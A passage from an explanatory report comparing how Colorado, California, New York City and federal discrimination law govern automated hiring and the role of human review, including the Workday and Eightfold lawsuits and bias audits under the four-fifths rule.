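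The remaining duties mostly concern individual decisions. Employers must give notice, explain adverse decisions, let people correct their data, offer a review on request and keep records for three years. The new Act costs employers less to comply with, but it drops the checks best suited to bulk screening. An applicant who asks for a review may get her own rejection reversed, but neither she nor the reviewer will learn if the tool rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. An employer would find that out by comparing pass rates, which the Act doesn't require.

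### Which decisions the Act covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a consequential decision as one that relates to a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in any of seven fields: employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A decision about pay or other terms also counts if it is reasonably likely to materially limit someone's access to one of these fields.

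The Act excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions", and gives these examples:

- routine scheduling;
- classroom personalisation;
- administrative routing;
- customer service triage;
- communication of decisions;
- workflow management.

The exclusion applies only if the process doesn't materially influence matters such as selection or compensation. Software that moves a shift by an hour is therefore exempt, but software that cuts an hourly worker's hours by a third probably isn't. Colorado's law in effect combines a list of fields with a test of each decision's impact.

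Other exclusions cover advertising, fraud prevention, narrow procedural tasks, and tools that summarise information for a person without producing a score or other inference that influences the outcome. The EU, by contrast, classifies software that targets job advertisements as high-risk.

The employment field also covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so it probably excludes a self-employed driver whose account a platform deactivates. If the platform acted on suspected fraud, the exclusion for fraud prevention would be another obstacle to a claim. The people who brought the Uber and Ola cases in Amsterdam might therefore have had no claim under Colorado's Act.

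In other respects the Act is broader than the EU's. Its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) includes any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The technology needn't involve AI, so the filter that rejects applicants without a payroll certificate may qualify, although the Act exempts databases and spreadsheets that need human analysis. General-purpose chatbots are exempt only if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy prohibits that use. A manager who pastes in résumés and asks for a ranking seems to lose the exemption.

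Small employers and nonprofits are not exempt, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### When a score counts as an influence

The Colorado Act's main duties apply only if the software "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means the software's output must be more than a negligible factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

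The second condition is hard to check. When a manager rejects an applicant who scored 71, nobody can observe what the manager would have done without the score. The legislature allowed the Attorney General, Phil Weiser, to deal with such problems through presumptions, and he adopted rules on 19 November 2026. The rules were not yet final in early December, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters that quotes the adopted text.

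Under Rule 6.2, an output is presumed to have materially influenced a hiring decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. A recruiter who sees the score therefore triggers the presumption. The presumption concerns only whether the Act applies, not whether the employer discriminated.

In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager examines work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

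Staney lists the kinds of evidence that count:

- the decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the software's output;
- the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- the decision-maker had the authority to conduct a review of their own;
- the decision-maker had relevant expertise;
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

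Most of this evidence concerns how the manager worked rather than how often the manager disagreed with the software. That helps with the problem SCHUFA left open, which is that agreement rates alone couldn't distinguish a careful recruiter from one who simply follows the score. Only the careful recruiter can produce notes on the candidates and a calendar that shows enough time to review them.

Such evidence is still indirect. A manager who sees a low score before a 40-minute interview may judge the answers more harshly because of it. The employer might well rebut the presumption by pointing to the manager's notes, time spent and authority, even though the score had changed the outcome. The employer could avoid this problem by having managers record their judgement before they see the score. Under the wording that Staney quotes, a score that nobody opens until after the decision wouldn't trigger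 the presumption.

The rule most clearly affects applicants whose files nobody opens. If a recruiter receives 1,000 applications and reads only the top 50, notes on those 50 might rebut the presumption for each of them. For the other 950, the recruiter considered only their place on the list, so the employer has no evidence to offer. Under Article 22, the employer could at least argue that the software only set the reading order. That argument is weaker in Colorado because the Act names ranking as one way to influence a decision.

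### What a rejected applicant can ask for

An employer must tell people that it uses covered software before the software influences a decision about them. A prominent public notice, such as a link on the application page, is enough.

Further duties follow an "adverse outcome", which the Colorado General Assembly defines as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity, or their selection or compensation for it. Rejections and dismissals clearly qualify. Materially worse pay than similar people receive can also qualify, if it is likely to limit or fundamentally alter a person's access to the opportunity. It is doubtful whether a starting salary of $49,000 instead of $50,000 would meet that test.

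The table combines the Act's deadline for the first disclosure with the deadlines that Staney reports from the adopted rules.

| What the employer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Describe the decision and the software's role in it, and explain the person's rights | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for more information, such as the tool's name and the sources of the data | 15 days after the request |
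| Confirm that it has received a request for human review | 10 days after the request |
| Complete the human review | 45 days after the request |

Applicants often don't know there is anything to contest, which limits review on request. The disclosure addresses this weakness. In Colorado, the applicant ranked 400th should receive a plain-language account of what the software did.

However, she may receive it too late to get the job. If the employer takes the full 30 days and she replies at once, the review can end 75 days after her rejection. The Act does not require the employer to keep the post open. The timetable suits a dismissed employee better, because the employer can often reinstate her or pay her for the time lost.

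She can also correct factual errors in her data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software counted her parental leave as unemployment, she can have the record changed. She needs the human review to challenge her score of 71.

The Colorado General Assembly defines meaningful human review as requiring a reviewer who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and is trained in conducting the review. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which in hiring would presumably include the résumé, work samples and interview notes. They must not "default to the system output", and they need enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors. Developers must supply the tool's known limitations and, where human review applies, instructions for it.

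Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. An employer therefore can't satisfy an applicant's request by running her résumé through the ranker again or through a different model. The reviewer may apparently still see the original score, since the Act requires the reviewer to understand it. A strict reading would also bar the reviewer from using AI to search a long personnel file, which might slow the review without making it more independent.

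### How far "commercially reasonable" limits the review

Employers must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act doesn't define the phrase, though the adopted rules add guidance on it. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* suggests that an employer could use it to avoid the duty altogether. Littler argues that a tool may not be worth its cost if the employer must also set up a parallel process for human review, and that the employer may then have a reasonable argument for not offering review.

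This would defeat much of the purpose of the right. Employers buy screening tools to avoid reading applications, so having a person read them will nearly always look uneconomic. The employers that reject the most people without reading their applications would also have the strongest argument that review is uneconomic.

The time an employer spends on reviews depends on how many people ask for one. Suppose it hires eight of 1,000 applicants. If 5% of the 992 rejected applicants request a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the employer needs about 17 hours, which is manageable for eight hires. If half of them ask, it needs about 165 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time. An employer might reasonably say that 165 hours is too much, but it can't know how many people will ask until it offers reviews. Under a sensible reading of the phrase, employers could limit the depth or number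 of reviews when demand is heavy, but could not refuse in advance to offer them.

### What business and consumer groups wanted

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal comments on the rules until 13 July 2026 and filed a first draft on 11 August. It issued a revised draft on 6 October and accepted formal comments until at least 26 October, the day of the public hearing.

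In the August draft, the presumption applied only if the output was also consistent with the final decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. A manager who rejected someone with a high score wouldn't have triggered it. The adopted text is somewhat stricter, since the presumption now seems to apply whichever way the manager decided. A departure from the output is just one kind of evidence the employer can use to rebut it.

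Business groups wanted a narrower presumption and more time. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the Attorney General to bring the presumption closer to the Act's wording. He also asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The Attorney General's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapted. Crenshaw replied that this statement isn't binding and doesn't define those violations, and complained that the office hadn't estimated the cost of compliance. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about timing and about conflicts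 with existing laws.

The complaint about timing is partly justified. Employers had six weeks between the adoption of the rules and 1 January, and many have never recorded how their managers reach decisions. But the legislature set the date in May, and a version of the presumption had been public since August. The objection to the presumption itself is weaker. The Act expressly allows presumptions, and an employer that conducts proper interviews should be able to rebut this one, even though it treats both of the Act's conditions as met merely because someone saw a score.

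By contrast, EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged stronger rules in October, and EPIC sent a lawyer, Kara Williams, to testify at the hearing. The three consumer groups had already commented on the definition of "materially influence" in July.

The adopted text is closer to the consumer groups' position on the points that matter most for hiring. It keeps the presumption, and it keeps the ban on automated help in the review, which MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* noted in the August draft. The Act still takes effect on 1 January.

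### California's test of human involvement

California's rules come from regulations under the state's consumer privacy law, which also protects employees and job applicants. They apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan lists as annual revenue of about $28 million, processing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earning more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

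The regulations cover "significant decisions", a category close to Colorado's, but they define ADMT much more narrowly. The technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
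- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If one person meets all three requirements, the tool isn't ADMT, and the employer has none of the duties that come with ADMT, such as giving notice, explaining the decision or offering an appeal. A recruiter who confirms 950 rejections in bulk wouldn't meet the requirements, because the recruiter hasn't analysed any other information. A manager who reads every file but doesn't know what a score of 71 means wouldn't meet them either.

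The test is demanding if an employer applies it honestly, but it concerns the reviewer's abilities and conduct, which the employer is the first to judge. A business that concludes its managers are sufficiently involved doesn't have to tell applicants about the tool, so applicants are unlikely to question that conclusion.

### The opt-out, the appeal and the exception for hiring

When a tool qualifies as ADMT, California imposes heavier duties than Colorado does. Before using the tool, the business must explain how it works, what kinds of personal information affect its output and what role a person plays. The business must also explain how it will make decisions about people who opt out, and state that it is not allowed to retaliate against them. After using the tool, it must explain to anyone who asks how the tool processed their information, what output it produced and how the business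 used that output.

The business must also give people a choice that Colorado doesn't offer. It can let them opt out and have their case decided by another process, or let them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Opting out protects people before anything has gone wrong, but few applicants can judge in advance whether software or a busy recruiter would treat them better. An appeal comes after the decision, when the applicant knows the result.

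Employers don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for most hiring tools. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the requirement doesn't apply if a business uses the tool solely to assess a person's ability to perform when making an admission or hiring decision, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The regulations make a similar exception for tools that allocate work or set pay. The opt-out or appeal therefore matters mainly for promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal.

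The exception replaces a right to individual review with a condition on the whole system. This is partly sensible, because an employer that wants to rely on the exception needs some evidence that the tool works. Many may struggle to produce any, since few employers in SHRM's survey formally measured the success of their AI. But a tool that works well on average still rejects some good applicants, and the exception leaves them with no one to appeal to. It would also cover a résumé ranker that rejects 950 people whose résumés no one has read, and this kind of use produces the most individual mistakes.

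### Discipline and dismissal under SB 947

California's legislature first tried to regulate automated management with SB 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have required employers to notify workers about automated systems used in many employment decisions, and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He shared the concern about harm to workers, but objected that the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements even on businesses with innocuous tools. He also wanted to see first how well the new privacy regulations worked.

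SB 947 is the successor bill, by the same senator, Jerry McNerney. Newsom signed it in autumn 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It focuses on discipline and dismissal, where the evidence of serious harm is strongest. As introduced, the bill barred employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. The signed text, which determines employers' exact duties, may differ.

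A ban on sole reliance applies before the decision takes effect, whereas Colorado's review comes afterwards and only on request. Under the ban, a dismissed worker therefore doesn't have to know her rights or wait weeks for an answer. As under Article 22, the difficulty is determining when reliance is "sole". The warehouse manager described earlier may read the whole file before signing a dismissal, but every fact in it came from the system. Unless the manager also hears the worker's explanation or checks whether the scanner was faulty, the decision seems to rest on the system alone.

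### One rejection under three laws

Suppose a manager sees that a candidate scored 71, interviews the candidate and then rejects them. SB 947 doesn't apply, because the employer hasn't disciplined or dismissed anyone. The result under the other two sets of rules depends on what the manager did and what the employer can prove. The table assumes the score played no part at an earlier stage, and its entries are inferences from the rules.

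| What the manager does | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects on the score alone | The Act applies, and the candidate can request a review | The rules apply, but the hiring exception probably rules out an appeal |
| Sees the score, understands it, interviews the candidate and keeps notes | The employer can probably rebut the presumption | The rules don't apply |
| Does the same but keeps no notes | The presumption probably stands | The rules don't apply, though the employer may struggle to show why |
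| Sees a score they don't understand, then interviews the candidate | The employer may rebut the presumption with evidence of the interview | The rules apply, because the manager fails the first part of the test |
| Interviews and decides before seeing the score | The presumption doesn't arise | The rules don't apply |

The third row shows the main difference between the states. The manager behaves exactly as in the second row, which is what matters in California. In Colorado, the lack of notes probably brings the employer under the Act, so the candidate receives a disclosure and can ask for a review. The fourth row partly reverses the positions, because California requires the manager to understand the score, while Colorado gives more weight to what else the manager considered.

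Both states let an employer avoid the rules if a person is really involved in the decision, and they differ mainly in who bears the risk when the facts are uncertain. Under Colorado's rule, an employer will sometimes have to send a letter and perhaps review a file even though the score didn't affect the decision. California's rule will sometimes miss a decision in which a trained manager simply followed the score, and the applicant never learns that software played a part. The employer holds nearly all the evidence and can easily record it at the time, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the employer.

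The presumption also burdens careful employers. Some will ask managers to write notes for the file that add nothing to the decision. A form with boxes for "time spent" and "other evidence considered" is easy to complete without much thought, so investigators would have to compare it with calendars and interview records to learn whether the review took place.

### Who will enforce the rules

In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and a rejected applicant can't sue under it. If the Attorney General thinks an employer can fix a violation, the employer first gets notice and 60 days to fix it. The Attorney General may skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement expires at the start of 2030. For the budget year 2026–27, the General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming the department would need an additional 0.4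 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the department will probably check very few of employers' claims that their managers reviewed candidates properly.

Colorado can't bring cases for now. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law, and that enforcement of the law's replacement is also suspended. Weiser agreed to the suspension on 27 April, before the legislature passed the replacement, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Staney says the court's order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

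The Act may therefore take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it. Employers would still have to comply by law, and two weeks is too short to reconstruct records of interviews held months earlier. The lawsuit's prospects are uncertain, partly because the law it originally challenged has been replaced. The new Act has no duty of reasonable care and requires no impact assessments, so arguments against those provisions may not apply to a law about notices and reviews.

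Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's 2024 law in particular. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither had displaced Colorado's Act or California's regulations by early December 2026.

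An employer that hires in both Colorado and California must apply two definitions of ADMT and give two kinds of notice. If it also lays people off in Connecticut, it has had to disclose whether AI was involved since October 2026, as Mills notes. Supporters of a single federal standard can argue that it could remove this duplication. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal right to notice or review, the payroll applicant would lose the right to reconsideration that Colorado has just given her.

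## How do discrimination law and bias audits govern automated hiring?

Discrimination law makes employers, and perhaps the companies that sell them software, liable for discriminatory results, whether a person or a program produced them. This gives employers a reason to compare groups' pass rates, which Colorado's Act doesn't require. Discrimination law doesn't grade decisions by impact or require a person to review them. New York City also requires employers to test some hiring tools for discriminatory results and publish the figures.

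### The four-fifths rule

American agencies use a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. An investigator divides each group's pass rate at a selection step by the pass rate of the most successful group. A result below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

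Suppose a résumé ranker passes 30% of men and 21% of women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 21/30, or 0.70, below the threshold of 0.8. The ranker would have to pass 24% of women to reach the threshold.

The ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in seven with 100 men and 100 women, but about one time in a thousand with 500 of each. The guidelines therefore allow investigators to discount a low ratio based on small numbers. Investigators can also treat a ratio above 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice.

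The result also depends on whether the investigator compares pass rates or rejection rates. A tool that passes 90% of men and 75% of women satisfies the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of the pass rates is 0.83, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

A low ratio also doesn't show what caused the gap. In the next table, an employer uses one ranker for two jobs, and the ranker passes men and women at the same rate within each job.

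| Job | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 80 of 200 (40%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Payroll manager | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 190 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 90 of 300 (30%) | 63 of 300 (21%) |

The overall ratio is 0.70 only because more of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. Pooling jobs can also hide a real disparity if a tool favours men in one job and women in another. A good ratio doesn't show that the tool picks the right people, since choosing 30% of each group at random would give a ratio close to 1.00.

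### How a claim proceeds under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this prohibition covers neutral requirements with discriminatory effects. Duke Power had required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

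The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim today. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice, such as the ranker, causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example with a study linking applicants' scores to their later performance. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. For example, a version of the ranker that ignores gaps in employment history might predict performance just as well and pass more women.

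An employer can't correct a disparity by setting the cut-off at 70 for women and 75 for men, because Title VII also prohibits different cut-offs for different groups. The employer has to change what the tool measures for everyone.

A recruiter's involvement doesn't defeat a claim, since an employer is just as liable for a biased test that people administer. But it can make the first step harder, because if the ranker supplies 50 names and a recruiter picks eight, the plaintiff has to work out how much of the final gap between groups came from the ranker. Pass rates at each stage would show this, but the employer holds them.

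### The federal retreat

President Trump issued an executive order on 23 April 2025 directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The EEOC later told its staff to close all pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025).

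The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its opinion of 9 June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that its practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and plaintiffs would have to meet stricter standards to prove causation and the existence of an equally effective alternative.

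The worry about pressure is reasonable, since the easiest way to improve a ratio is to favour the group that is behind. But the Office's reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because the Office presumes that aptitude tests and high-school requirements are job-related, and the Supreme Court rejected such requirements there. The Office replies that Duke Power's history made intentional discrimination a serious risk.

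The opinion doesn't bind courts. It lacks the force of law, so employers can still face liability, according to Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII. The Office also expressly set aside age discrimination, which falls under a different statute.

In practice, though, private plaintiffs have lost the help of an agency with investigators and access to employers' records. A rejected applicant rarely knows anyone's result but her own. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 8 December 2026 it voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule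 requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) notes that the agency had used those reports to set priorities and inform some investigations. The reports could suggest where to investigate, but they covered employees rather than applicants, so they could not show whom a ranker rejected.

Employers are now unsure whether to keep testing their tools for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Stopping would be risky for most of them, because private plaintiffs and many states can still bring claims.

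### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest American case about hiring software began when one applicant, Derek Mobley, sued Workday in 2023. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and says they all rejected him. He filed a discrimination charge in June 2021, and his later lawsuit alleged that Workday's tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability.

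Workday wasn't the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley needed another basis for liability. Federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. The complaint described a rejection that reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

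The EEOC supported the agent theory at the time, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the judge acted partly to avoid loopholes in liability. Otherwise a vendor could say it employed nobody, and its customers could say they didn't know how the software worked. SCHUFA and the German banks had left a loan applicant in much the same position. The theory doesn't release employers from liability, as the lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella.

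On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, so applicants aged 40 and over could join one lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed it was the first such certification in the country for AI in hiring. Workday had pointed to differences between the applicants, but the judge found them "alike in the central way that matters" because Workday's system had allegedly sorted and ranked them all (quoted in Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). More than 15,000 people joined the lawsuit.

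In June 2026, the judge also let claims under California law proceed, even for people who lived and applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday built and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that an agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination. One surviving claim is that the software can infer illness from employment gaps. The judge dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

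Workday tried to break up the group on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

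The case could therefore depend on what recruiters did with the scores. If employers used the scores in very different ways, each applicant might have to sue alone, and few could afford to. Human involvement would then protect Workday even if no recruiter had ever corrected one of the software's mistakes. But if the scores determined which applications recruiters opened, we learn little about the people they never considered from knowing that recruiters made the final choice.

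The plaintiffs' larger problem may be that the records they obtained contain no ages, so their expert didn't analyse age. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applicants for any job are rejected or hear nothing. A useful test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers, but that requires the missing ages.

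### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are challenging hiring scores under laws that don't require them to prove discrimination. They applied for jobs in 2025 through Eightfold, an AI hiring platform that serves companies such as Microsoft and Chevron, and neither got past the automated screening. In January 2026 they sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and related California laws.

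The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates "consumer reports", which include files that outside agencies compile on people's character or background for employers. Before obtaining such a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy, and she can dispute errors with the agency.

The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's applicant scores, which run from 0 to 5, are consumer reports. They allege that the company compiles data from online sources, including social media profiles, and gives applicants no chance to correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Eightfold replied in April that it makes software employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide, and that it isn't a reporting agency, as MLex's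 *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on that argument by early December. The outcome may depend largely on where the data came from, because a program that scores only the résumé an applicant submitted looks less like a background check.

Human involvement matters less here than in Mobley's case. The plaintiffs stress that the software assessed applicants before anyone looked at them, but the Act's duties depend on the report. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* points out that these duties can apply whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision. An employer couldn't avoid them by having a manager approve each rejection.

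A victory would let applicants see and correct their files, but it wouldn't require anyone to reconsider a low score based on accurate data. The Act also allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, so a class of one million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion from a vendor.

### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to test hiring and promotion tools but doesn't set a standard the tools must meet. It applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends people and "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors.

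Involving a person in the decision can therefore mean that the law doesn't cover a tool. An employer that gives a ranking tool's score 30% of the weight, and experience and an interview 35% each, doesn't need an audit. The law probably does cover a tool that alone determines which 50 of 1,000 applicants a recruiter considers, but the employer is the first to decide whether it applies.

For a covered tool, the employer must have an independent auditor test it no more than a year before use. The auditor calculates ratios like the 0.70 above for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.70, though the figure could help someone sue. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it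 might not reveal the kind of age bias Mobley alleges.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use automated hiring tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law's definition. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law, a problem the paper calls "null compliance".

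Violations of New York City's bias audit law can cost up to $1,500 each per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and received two in two years. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the New York State Comptroller audited the department's work in December 2025, state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

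Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants who get no notice have no reason to suspect that software scored them. The law's narrow definition weakens enforcement further, because an employer that expects a bad audit result has the strongest reason to conclude that its recruiters' judgement outweighs the score and that the law therefore doesn't cover its tool.

### Illinois, California and Connecticut

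Three states have instead applied or adapted their discrimination laws to automated decisions. None of the rules in the table requires employers to have a person review each decision.

| State | In force | Liability for results | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (Human Rights Act amendment) | 1 January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | Notice when AI is used for these decisions; no use of ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected groups |
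| California (civil rights regulations) | 1 October 2025 | Existing discrimination law, including disparate impact, covers automated systems | Four years of records; testing for bias, or its absence, can count as evidence |
| Connecticut (Public Act 26-15) | Mostly 1 October 2026 | Using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim | Notice duties for systems deployed from 1 October 2027 |

The Connecticut dates come from Pillsbury's *AI Workforce Regulation*. California's civil rights regulations cover even systems that only assist a person, so they still apply when a trained manager's involvement exempts an employer from the state's ADMT rules.

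California's approach to bias testing may work better than New York's. An employer in California can skip the test, but if someone sues, it will have to defend its hiring tool without one. It therefore has a reason to test even without inspections, but only if it thinks a lawsuit is likely. It also has a reason to fix any problems it finds, because an ignored bad result would look worse in court than no result.

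### Testing outcomes and reviewing cases

If a ranker passes 30% of 500 men and 21% of 500 women, it rejects 395 women. A recruiter could read all 395 applications and find every rejection defensible, because the disparity appears only when the women's pass rate is compared with the men's. An audit finds it by dividing one rate by the other. It also shows that another 45 women would have passed at the men's rate.

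If the pymetrics system had recommended all racial groups at equal rates, about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

But an audit can't identify which 45 of the 395 women should have passed, so it gives none of them another chance. It also misses mistakes that affect all groups equally. Suppose the software overlooks the payroll applicant's certificate because her résumé has two columns, though a person who opened the résumé would see it at once. If the software makes this mistake as often for men as for women, the ratio stays at 1.00.

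Lawsuits can compensate individuals, but they are slow. By the March 2027 hearing, nearly six years will have passed since Mobley filed his charge, and the court will still be deciding who may sue together. A review within weeks is more useful to someone who needs a job, provided the reviewer finds the mistake.

An employer can also use an audit to decide which applications to review. If the audit traces the gap to a penalty for time out of work, a recruiter can reread only the rejected applications that show time out of work, from both men and women. The vendor can then remove the penalty before the next vacancy.

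## What are the reasons for having a person decide when the stakes are high?

Canada's directive reserves the final decision for a person at its two highest impact levels, and the bill that became California's SB 947 originally barred employers from dismissing anyone based on software output alone. Green (2021) documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that policymakers, software vendors and courts often present human discretion as the safeguard for people's rights. They rarely specify what the person is supposed to achieve.

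*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles for a person in an automated decision. The person may correct the system's output, take over when the system fails (resilience), give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. They may also slow the process down (friction) or help others use the system (interface). In two less admirable roles, the person is there to show that somebody has done something about automation ("stand-in"), or to preserve a job ("warm body"). One person can fill several roles, but each requires different information and powers. The kind of reviewer an employer needs therefore depends on why it wants one. People who favour review give at least six reasons.

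### Correcting mistakes

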